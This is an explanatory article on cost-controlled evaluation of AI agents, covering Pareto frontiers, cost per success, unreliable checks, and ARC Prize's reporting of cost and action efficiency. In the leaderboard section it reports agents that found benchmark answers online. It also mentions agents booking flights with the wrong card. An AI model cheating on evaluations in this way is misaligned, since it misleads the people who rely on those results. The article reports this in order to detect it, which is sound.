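### Building a Pareto frontier

Suppose five invented systems each attempt the same 100 tasks once.

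| System | Cost per task | Score | On the Pareto frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | $0.50 | 30% | Yes |
| W | $2 | 50% | Yes |
| X | $3 | 45% | No |
| Y | $6 | 55% | Yes, unless buyers can mix systems |
| Z | $10 | 75% | Yes |

We find the Pareto frontier by sorting the systems from cheapest to most expensive and keeping each one that scores higher than every cheaper system. V stays because nothing is cheaper. W, Y and Z stay because each scores higher than everything above it in the table. X drops out because W solves more tasks for less money.

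Someone with many tasks could do better than Y by sending a random half to W and the other half to Z. This would cost $6 per task on average, the same as Y, and solve 62.5% of the tasks instead of 55%. *AI Agents That Matter* therefore draws a stricter frontier that allows for such mixtures, and Y falls below it. Kapoor and colleagues do the same in their Holistic Agent Leaderboard and add the option of using no agent, which costs nothing and solves nothing. Without that option, the cheapest system is always on the frontier, even if it solves almost no tasks.

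The frontier also shows how much each improvement costs. W costs $1.50 more per task than V and solves 20 more tasks in every 100, so each additional success costs $7.50. Moving from W to Z costs $32 per additional success. W is therefore the best choice for an employer who values a solved task at $20, and Z is the best choice for one who values it at $50.

With only 100 tasks, the five-point gap between W and X could easily be due to chance. *AI Agents That Matter* treats an agent as beaten only if another is significantly better on both score and cost, so a system just below the frontier may still belong on it.

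### Comparing curves instead of points

Many models let the user choose how much the model reasons before answering. Each setting has its own cost and score, so a plot of score against cost shows each model as a curve instead of a single point. The table shows two invented models with three settings each.

| Reasoning setting | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 45% at $1 | 40% at $2 |
| Medium | 58% at $3 | 62% at $4 |
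| High | 66% at $12 | 72% at $9 |

M is cheaper and more accurate than N when both models run at the low setting, but the reverse is true when both run at high. If a tester runs M at high and N at medium, M seems more capable and N seems better value. The full curves show that M is the better choice up to about $3 per task and N is better from about $4. M's high setting is not worth using, because N scores higher and costs less.

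Companies define reasoning settings differently, so using settings with the same name doesn't make a comparison equal. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, "high" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI does not publish the figure for its own. Changing the scaffold or spending cap can also change a model's score and cost. A tester who can afford only one run per model should at least choose settings that cost about the same.

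### Simple baselines on HumanEval

The demand for cost control in agent evaluation comes largely from *AI Agents That Matter*, a July 2024 paper by a group at Princeton University. The paper cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, to show how much repeated attempts can raise a score. AlphaCode's accuracy rose from nearly zero to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem and to over 30% with a million.

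The researchers ran their own experiments on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with a few example tests that an agent can run on its code, and a separate set of tests determines the score. Three elaborate agents were among the leaders at the time. LDB debugs its code when a test fails, LATS explores alternative versions of the program, and Reflexion makes the model write down what went wrong before it tries again.

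The researchers compared these agents with three much simpler strategies. "Retry" runs the same model up to five times, stopping when the code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature setting, which makes the model's output more random. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The table gives average results over five runs at April 2024 prices.

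| System | Score | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

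The most accurate elaborate agent, LDB with GPT-4, scored 0.1 percentage points higher than warming, or about a sixth of one problem, and cost 2.6 times as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. The version of LDB that wrote code with GPT-4 and debugged it with GPT-3.5 was slightly cheaper than warming but less accurate, so the statement in the paper's text that LDB costs over 50% more than warming isn't true of every version.

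The researchers knew of no earlier paper that had compared its agent with these baselines on HumanEval. Developers had credited their agents' gains to planning, reflection and debugging, but extra attempts might have achieved the same gains. This is a reason to control for cost even when saving money is not a goal. But HumanEval is an easy benchmark, and the researchers accept that the elaborate techniques may help on harder problems.

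### What developers and users need to know

*AI Agents That Matter* also argues that model developers and users need different measures of cost. Researchers testing a new training method usually compare parameters or computing power, partly because dollar prices favour companies large enough to run models cheaply. A company choosing an agent for its product needs to know the price it will pay.

The developer's measure of cost can mislead a user choosing a model. Mistral, a French AI company, promoted one of its models with a chart of performance against active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Its earlier Mixtral 8x7B appeared on that chart to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B in June 2024.

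The way a benchmark presents its tasks can also distort costs. NovelQA, which tests whether models can answer questions about novels, asks all the questions about a novel at once, so the model reads the book only once. Real users would probably ask one question at a time, and the model would have to process the whole novel each time. A system that looks up relevant passages and gives the model only those costs half as much as giving it the whole book when the questions are asked together, and less than a twentieth as much when they are asked separately, at about the same accuracy.

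### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to make cost-controlled comparisons routine. Previously, testers had often used different scaffolds for different models on the same benchmark. Only two of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks already had results for four or more of its models with the same scaffold.

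The leaderboard's software runs any compatible scaffold on any of the benchmarks and records the tokens and cost of every run. The benchmarks cover coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, but some benchmarks cost far more than others. An evaluation cost $13 on average on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. The researchers left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected running it to cost about $20,000.

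On a typical benchmark, fewer than a third of the models were on the Pareto frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it for seven of the nine benchmarks, and GPT-5 for four. DeepSeek R1 was never on it. On ScienceAgentBench, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. These results use prices from September 2025 and models that now have successors, so the rankings are out of date.

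Spending more on reasoning often failed to improve accuracy. The researchers ran four models at a lower and a higher reasoning setting, in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of these, the higher setting produced equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. On six of the nine benchmarks, however, models that used more tokens tended to score higher than models that used fewer.

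Scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark usually scored higher than a general-purpose one, but the general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons. In the paper's most striking example, from Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 cost $171 with one scaffold and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 with another, yet their scores were two points apart. Because the models differed as well as the scaffolds, this example doesn't show how much of the ninefold difference in cost was due to the scaffold.

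Kapoor and colleagues also used AI models to search the records of the runs for signs of cheating, and identified eight cases in which an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. They discarded all results from one scaffold because its instructions included some of the benchmark's own examples. These checks are especially important when the ranking includes cost, because looking up an answer can be cheaper than working it out. An agent that cheats could therefore reach the frontier with both a higher score and a lower cost.

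### Cost per success

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) introduced the cost per success for language models, drawing on economists' work on the efficiency of producers. It is *c*/*p*, where *c* is the average cost of an attempt and *p* is the success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* regardless of earlier attempts, a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so its expected cost is *c*/*p*. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite.

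The ranking can change when *c* includes the cost of checking. The table compares three invented agents, first with free checking and then with a person who checks each attempt at a cost of $10.

| Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success, free checking | Cost per success, $10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | $5.00 | $55 |
| $4 | 60% | $6.67 | $23 |
| $30 | 90% | $33 | $44 |

The $1 agent is the cheapest when checking is free and the most expensive when each check costs $10, because it needs five attempts per success on average and the employer pays to check each one. The $4 agent is cheaper than the $1 agent once a check costs more than $0.50, which is half a minute of work at $60 an hour. The $30 agent is the cheapest of the three only if a check costs more than $48.

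The same table can include a human expert, for example one who reliably does the task for $50 and whose work nobody needs to check. All three agents are cheaper than this expert if checking their work is free, but the $1 agent is more expensive than the expert if each check costs $10.

Erol and colleagues include a human expert as an option on their frontier. They assume that the expert always succeeds, so the expert's cost per success is the price of the expert's time. They set this at $20 for a problem from AIME, an American mathematics contest. For each problem, they take the cost of the cheapest option, whether model or expert, and average these costs over the benchmark. Unlike the Pareto frontier, the result is a single lowest cost, which they also use to track how fast costs fall.

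When o3-mini was the only model available, the average cost for AIME was $2.03, although one attempt cost about $0.02. Almost all of the $2.03 was the expert's fee for the roughly one problem in ten that o3-mini failed in all eight attempts. A real buyer would probably pay more, because the calculation assumes that the buyer knows in advance which problems need the expert. The results for AIME and for the three agents above also depend on the assumptions behind *c*/*p*, which often fail.

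### When attempts are not independent

The formula gives $6.67 for the $4 agent whether it has a 60% chance on every task or always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100. An employer who retries failed tasks can get them all done at that price only in the first case.

Suppose the employer allows up to five attempts per task and checking is free. In the second case, the 60 solvable tasks cost $4 each, and the other 40 use all five attempts and cost $20 each. The total is $1,040 for 60 successes, or $17.33 per success. Raising the limit to ten attempts would increase the cost to $30.67 per success without solving any more tasks.

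Real models are usually somewhere in between. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the example of Llama-3-8B, a small model that solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The model's measured success rates on individual problems imply only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to another model may not help much either. Llama-3-8B and Google's small model Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates.

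The average cost per success is also ambiguous when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent that costs $4 per attempt has a 90% chance of solving one task and a 10% chance of solving another. Its average success rate is 50%, so its cost per success is $8. But retrying until both tasks are solved has an expected cost of $4.44 for the first and $40 for the second, an average of $22.22. The $8 figure is right for an employer who tries each task once and accepts the failures, and $22.22 is right for one who needs every task done. Erol and colleagues use the second method, calculating the cost for each problem before averaging. Evaluators should state which method they use.

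Even when attempts are independent, the number needed varies a lot. The $1 agent needs five attempts on average, but about one time in nine its first ten attempts will all fail. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that two options with the same expected cost can carry very different risks.

### When the check is unreliable

Retrying a model works only if somebody can tell when its answer is right. Erol and colleagues showed this by having a small model guess at random on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark. The guesser cost $0.0002 per success, compared with $8.07 for the best real model with an expert handling the problems it could not solve. The guesser is still useless, because nobody can pick out its right answers without already knowing them. The researchers suggest excluding such systems, shuffling the options to see whether the model gives the same answer again, or charging for failures.

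Most real checks are better than this but still make mistakes. Suppose a check accepts right answers with probability *t* and wrong answers with probability *f*. The probability that it accepts any one attempt is *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Iyengar shows that if the agent makes *N* attempts and submits a random one of those the check accepts, the chance of submitting a right answer is

(*tp* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

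The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and more attempts cannot raise it. The second factor is the chance that the check accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as *N* grows.

If the check accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, this ceiling is 71% for the $1 agent, 94% for the $4 agent and 99% for the $30 agent. The $1 agent's cost per success is still $5, but the employer also accepts two wrong answers for every five right ones. If each undetected mistake costs $20 to fix, the true cost per success is $13 for the $1 agent and $8 for the $4 agent.

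Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on HumanEval in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the check and a much larger set to decide whether the code was correct. Weaker models wrote more code that passed the first set but failed the second. Many of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries.

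The share of accepted answers that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy problems in the first few attempts, so the later attempts were on hard problems, where wrong code was more likely to be accepted. When the penalty for a bug was four times the value of a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis, even with free computing. If the penalty is high enough, it can be best not to use the model at all.

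Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, and it was weaker for some families of models, so the best number of attempts will vary. Stroebl and colleagues nevertheless say that their findings weaken the case for retrying made in *AI Agents That Matter*, which two of them led. That paper's own results hint at the problem, since escalation scored below a single attempt by GPT-4. Some wrong solutions from the cheaper models passed the example tests, so those tasks never reached GPT-4.

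The problem also occurs in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic with manual grading. The automatic grader accepted some solutions that people rejected, no matter how many solutions the model generated, and this happened more often on harder benchmarks. Adding more graders may not help if they make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that, on one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges.

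### The case against a single number

A ranking by cost per success favours systems that do easy tasks cheaply. Of the five systems at the start of this section, V has the lowest cost per success, at $1.67, compared with $13.33 for Z. But V leaves 70 of the 100 tasks unsolved. If it fails on the same 70 every time, retrying will not solve them, and an employer who needs them done must pay for Z or a person.

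Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, argue that a Pareto frontier does not show whether a buyer should choose a cheap model that makes mistakes or an expensive one that makes fewer. They propose a single number that includes the cost of mistakes. In its simplest form, the expected cost of a task is *c* + (1 − *p*) × *L*, where *c* is the cost of running the model on the task, *p* is the probability that it succeeds, and *L* is the amount the buyer would pay to avoid one error. They also add charges for delay and for declining to answer.

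If an error costs $20, the expected cost per task is $14.50 with V, $12 with W and $15 with Z, so W is best. If an error costs $100, Z is best, at $35 per task. The best choice changes from V to W when an error costs $7.50, and from W to Z when it costs $32. These thresholds equal the costs per additional success on the frontier. The two methods are therefore compatible, and the cost of an error determines which point on the frontier to choose.

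On difficult mathematics questions, Zellinger and Thomson found that reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.01, or more than $10 if each minute of delay cost $10. They conclude that companies automating meaningful work should usually buy the most powerful model, because mistakes are likely to cost far more than tokens.

The right price for an error is hard to determine. In a worked example for medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson calculate a price of $333 from the average malpractice payout and the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. This leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. A single price also treats all errors alike, but booking a flight with the wrong credit card, which Kapoor and colleagues found agents doing, is much worse than failing to book one. No single price suits a public leaderboard either, because its readers put different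 prices on errors. When the right price is uncertain, Zellinger and Thomson recommend calculating the best model for a range of prices.

Evaluators can publish cost per success without hiding the unsolved tasks if they also report how many tasks the agent solved at least once, how many it never solved, and how many attempts it had at each task.

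## How ARC Prize reports cost and efficiency

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested one model at two very different levels of spending and began requiring a cost with every reported score. Its leaderboards now plot score against cost per task, and its newest benchmark also compares the number of moves an agent makes with the number a person needs. ARC Prize publishes enough detail for outsiders to check many of its figures, including a set of cost estimates it has changed twice.

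### Why ARC Prize measures efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, introduced the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule from these and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to draw lines between blue squares and turn every rectangle that a line crosses blue. The puzzles require no specialist knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its newest benchmark, reports that people need about 30 seconds for an average task from the 2019 set. ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, has the same format but more complicated rules, and its tasks take people about five minutes.

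Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not as skill at any particular task. ARC Prize also has a practical reason to care about efficiency. A computer can solve some of the puzzles by trying enormous numbers of possible rules, which is how the winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20%. It's impossible to tell from the score alone whether a system searched this way or worked out the rule after a few tries, but the cost of the run gives some indication.

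However, cost in dollars is only a rough measure of intelligence as Chollet defines it. Cost depends on how much computing a system uses, while his definition is about how quickly the system learns. ARC Prize first measured learning speed directly in ARC-AGI-3.

### The o3-preview test

The December 2024 test used an early version of OpenAI's o3 that ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. OpenAI asked for two settings, with six and 1,024 samples (separate attempts) per task. ARC Prize ran both on 100 "semi-private" tasks, which it does not publish, and on 400 public ones. The table gives the results and the costs currently listed in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

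| Tasks | Samples per task | Tokens | Score | Listed cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% | $2,680 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% | $456,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 111 million | 82.8% | $66,772 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | 91.5% | $760,000 |

On the semi-private tasks, the high-compute run used 170 times as many tokens as the low-compute run and solved about 12 more tasks. At the listed prices, each extra task cost about $38,000. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* quotes Toby Ord, who calculated that o3-preview wrote about 43 million words per task, nearly as many as the Encyclopaedia Britannica contains. The average time per task rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, presumably because many samples ran in parallel.

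ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a $10,000 limit per run. The 75.7% result was within the limit and took first place, while the 87.5% result was far too expensive to qualify.

ARC Prize also reported paying people roughly $5 per task. The low-compute run, listed at about $27 per task, cost 5.4 times as much as a person, and the high-compute run cost 912 times as much. But $5 for 30 seconds of work is $600 an hour, so the fee probably covered much more than solving time, such as the trouble of taking part. At $60 an hour, the solving time would be worth $0.50, and the low-compute run would cost 54 times as much as the person.

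### Three prices for the same tokens

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so the model had no price. ARC Prize estimated its cost by multiplying the number of tokens by a price per million tokens, and has used three different prices. The next table shows the estimated cost of the 100 semi-private tasks at each price.

| Price per million tokens | Low-compute run | Per task | High-compute run | Per task |
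|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (December 2024) | $2,010 | $20 | $342,000 | $3,420 |
| $600 (March 2025) | $20,100 | $201 | $3,420,000 | $34,200 |
| $80 (December 2025) | $2,680 | $27 | $456,000 | $4,560 |

The price of $60 per million tokens is calculated from reported costs. The blogger Simon Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original cost of the low-compute run on the public tasks as $6,677 for 111 million tokens, or about $60 per million. ARC Prize withheld the cost of the high-compute runs at the time, but Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* later gave the foundation's estimate as about $3,400 per task, which is also consistent with $60 per million tokens.

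On 24 March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, the most expensive model OpenAI then sold. According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025), its co-founder Mike Knoop considered o1-pro a closer match because of how much computing o3-preview had used per answer. Press reports gave the new cost as $30,000 per task, less than the $34,200 that the token count implies. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* put the low-compute run at around $200 per task, which confirms the $600 price.

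ARC Prize's latest revision, dated 10 December 2025, uses o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. Three of the four costs in the current table match this price exactly. The fourth, $66,772 (or $167 per task) for the low-compute run on the public tasks, still reflects a price of $600 per million tokens. At $80, the run would have cost $8,880, or about $22 per task. The table therefore makes o3-preview appear to cost six times as much on a public task as on a semi-private one, although it used fewer tokens on the public task.

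The price also determined whether o3-preview qualified for the leaderboard. At $600 per million tokens, the run that took first place would have cost twice the $10,000 limit. The same run was within the limit at the price ARC Prize used in 2024 and is within it again at the current price.

Scaling up from a small run can be just as misleading. ARC Prize had said that the high-compute setting used roughly 172 times as much computing, so Willison multiplied the low-compute run's cost of $6,677 by 172 and got about $1.15 million for the 400 public tasks. But the high-compute run used only 86 times as many tokens, so at the original price per token it would have cost about $570,000.

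### Cost per task on the leaderboards

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of o3 that differed from o3-preview. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the new version used less compute per answer, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that it was smaller. ARC Prize tested both this version and o4-mini, a cheaper model, at three reasoning settings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives these results for the low and medium settings.

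| Model and setting | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low | $0.05 | 1.6% | 21% |
| o4-mini, medium | $0.23 | 2.3% | 42% |
| o3, low | $1.22 | 1.9% | 41% |
| o3, medium | $2.52 | 2.9% | 53% |

On ARC-AGI-2, the most expensive system cost 50 times as much as the cheapest and scored 1.3 points higher. That is a difference of one or two tasks out of 120, which is too small to rank the models by score.

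The costs in ARC Prize's table apply only to ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder paired o4-mini's 21% score on ARC-AGI-1 with a cost of five cents per task, but that cost is for ARC-AGI-2, where o4-mini scored 1.6%.

ARC Prize left out the high setting because both models often timed out or returned no answer. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 answered 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. That figure greatly overstates its accuracy on the full set, because the answers that came back first were more accurate and the missing tasks tended to be ones that weaker models also failed. Counting every missing answer as wrong would give about 30%, which is lower than o3's score at medium. Paying more for the high setting did not solve more tasks in this test, because much of the extra reasoning never produced an answer.

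ARC Prize also runs competitions with much tighter budgets. Its *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task. ARC Prize lists the 2025 winner, a team called NVARC, at 24.0% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.20 per task. That is about eight times the score of o3 at medium for less than a tenth of the cost, although the two systems were tested on different private sets of tasks. NVARC built its system for these puzzles, using a small model and artificially generated training data. The $0.20 covers running the system on the test but not preparing it.

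General-purpose models have since overtaken the competition winners. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a collection of ARC Prize's posts on Claude Opus 4.8, reports these scores and costs per task.

| Reasoning setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% at $0.67 | 62.2% at $1.68 |
| Medium | 91.5% at $0.91 | 71.7% at $2.39 |
| High | 92.0% at $1.04 | 72.1% at $2.74 |
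| Max | 92.5% at $2.33 | Incomplete because of timeouts |

Raising the setting from high to max on ARC-AGI-1 more than doubled the cost and raised the score by half a point. Even the low setting scored slightly higher than o3-preview's high-compute run, and at $0.67 it cost less than the $5 ARC Prize had paid people. In 2024 the foundation had predicted that such models would compete with human work on cost "within a fairly short timeline", and on these puzzles they did.

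How far the cost fell depends on which price we use for o3-preview. Opus 4.8 at low was about 6,800 times cheaper than the high-compute run at the current estimate, 5,100 times cheaper at the original estimate, and 51,000 times cheaper at the o1-pro price. A study of falling prices that used the o1-pro price, from March 2025, would overstate the decline by a factor of more than seven relative to the current estimate.

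By November 2026, scores on the older benchmarks were close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Nine other entries since June also have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Cost would be the natural way to distinguish models with the same score, but the list doesn't include it.

### Counting actions on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. An agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 games that it does not publish, keeps another 55 for competitions and has released 25 as a demonstration.

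The score measures action efficiency, which is the number of actions an agent needs to complete a level compared with the number a person needs. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they used and takes the one in the middle as the human baseline. If *h* is that person's number of actions and *a* is the agent's, the score for a completed level is

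*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²,

and an unfinished level scores zero. Squaring makes wasted actions expensive. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

Later levels count for more because each level's weight is its number. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5 and total 15. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, capped at the weighted share of levels the agent completed. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores. In this invented example, an agent completes four of five levels.

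| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 50 | 36% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 60 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.89, and dividing by 15 gives 39%. An agent that completes only four levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%, so the limit has no effect here. It would matter for an agent that finished the first four levels quickly and then got stuck. If the agent in this example had also finished level 5 in 60 actions, its score would have risen to 73%.

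The text of *ARC-AGI-3* limits a level score to 115%, but its formula squares the 1.15 and allows 132%. Suppose an agent needs half as many actions as people on the first four levels and twice as many on the fifth. The formula gives it 96.5% for the game, and the rule in the text gives it 85%. Most early scores were far too low for the difference to matter, but it could change the ranking of models near the top.

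A score of 100% is also higher than an ordinary person would get. ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. The baseline for a level excludes testers who failed to complete it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play on the public games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

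Only moves in the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that an agent can reason for as long as it likes without losing points, so one that spends $100 on reasoning before every move can still get a perfect score. ARC Prize therefore still plots cost next to the score, and an agent that does better on one measure can do worse on the other.

Because a full evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as humans do. An agent that reaches this limit could earn at most 4% for the level, so stopping it there barely affects the score.

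### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Opus 4.8 later reached about 1.5% for about $10,000. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize had tested it.

ARC Prize's scaffold, or harness, discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest part of the history when it grew too long. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise long histories. With those two features switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that using one standard set-up without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair.

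A company that buys the model will use it with OpenAI's features, so the standard set-up underestimates what the model can do and overestimates its cost. But if every developer uses its own scaffold, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and the Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for the 55 semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort.

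| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The harness mattered far more than the reasoning effort. With no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort on the Standard one, and it cost less. When Astra solved a game on both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

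More effort also usually made the run cheaper. From medium to max on the Standard harness, the score rose by 24 points while the cost fell by almost half. Low effort had the worst score in the table and still cost more than max. This is probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves, and every extra move means another request that includes the history.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the common comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, since both scores come from ARC Prize's provider-neutral testing. That is still a very large improvement for two months.

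Each of Astra's runs cost more than $17,000, but a September 2026 copy of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still had the note that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000. The limit that excluded o3-preview's best result in 2024 therefore no longer seems to apply in practice, at least on this benchmark.

Several models have since matched Astra's score. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. The list doesn't include costs or harnesses. Its entry for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which matches the Provider Adapter result, so the other high scores may also come from developers' own memory features. Without knowing the costs and harnesses, readers can't conclude much from differences of a point or two between these models.

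### Comparing Astra with paid players

On the Provider Adapter harness at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This made it more efficient than people by ARC Prize's measure, but it was still much more expensive.

ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Testers attempted about nine games per session, so each attempt cost about $12.78 before the bonus. Astra's best run cost $342 per game. If people completed every game they tried, each completed game would cost $17.78, and Astra would cost 19 times as much. But people often failed. If only two in ten attempts succeeded, the lowest rate ARC Prize accepts for a game, each completed game would cost about $69, and Astra would cost five times as much. The true ratio is probably between these two, because many games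 had six or more successful testers.

ARC Prize also gives a much lower estimate of human cost, based on the energy the brain uses. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour the electricity for a 90-minute session would cost 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents per game. On that basis, Astra cost about half a million times as much as a person. ARC Prize argues that energy is the closer comparison, since most of a tester's fee pays for their time and willingness to take part.

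This comparison counts only energy for the human, but OpenAI's price has to cover chips, buildings, staff and any profit as well as electricity. If electricity made up a tenth of the price, a figure invented for illustration, the ratio would fall to about 50,000. Energy is a sensible unit for comparing how efficiently brains and machines compute, if we use it for both. For an employer choosing between an agent and a person, the relevant ratio is the one based on pay, because they can't hire a person for the price of the energy their brain uses.

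### Pricing decisions and special preparation

Even the ratio based on pay depends on what OpenAI chooses to charge. Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at release. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40, with cached input down from $1.00 to $0.40. At the new prices, GPT-6 Astra's $18,817 run would cost about $7,500 to $15,000 for the same tokens, or 60% to 20% less, depending on how much of it was cached input.

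Outsiders can't tell how much of such a price cut comes from cheaper computing and how much from a commercial decision. ARC Prize has never claimed that dollars are a perfect measure, and in 2024 it called cost an "initial proxy" for efficiency. Its table for o3-preview also listed tokens, so we can correct the row with the outdated price. The table for Astra lists only scores and dollars, so readers can't recalculate those costs when prices change.

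Training a model on similar puzzles can also lower the cost of a run, because the model needs less trial and error, but the reported cost per task doesn't include that training. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training tasks and had not directly trained the released o3 on them. The released o3 scored much lower, but it also used less computing, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training helped.

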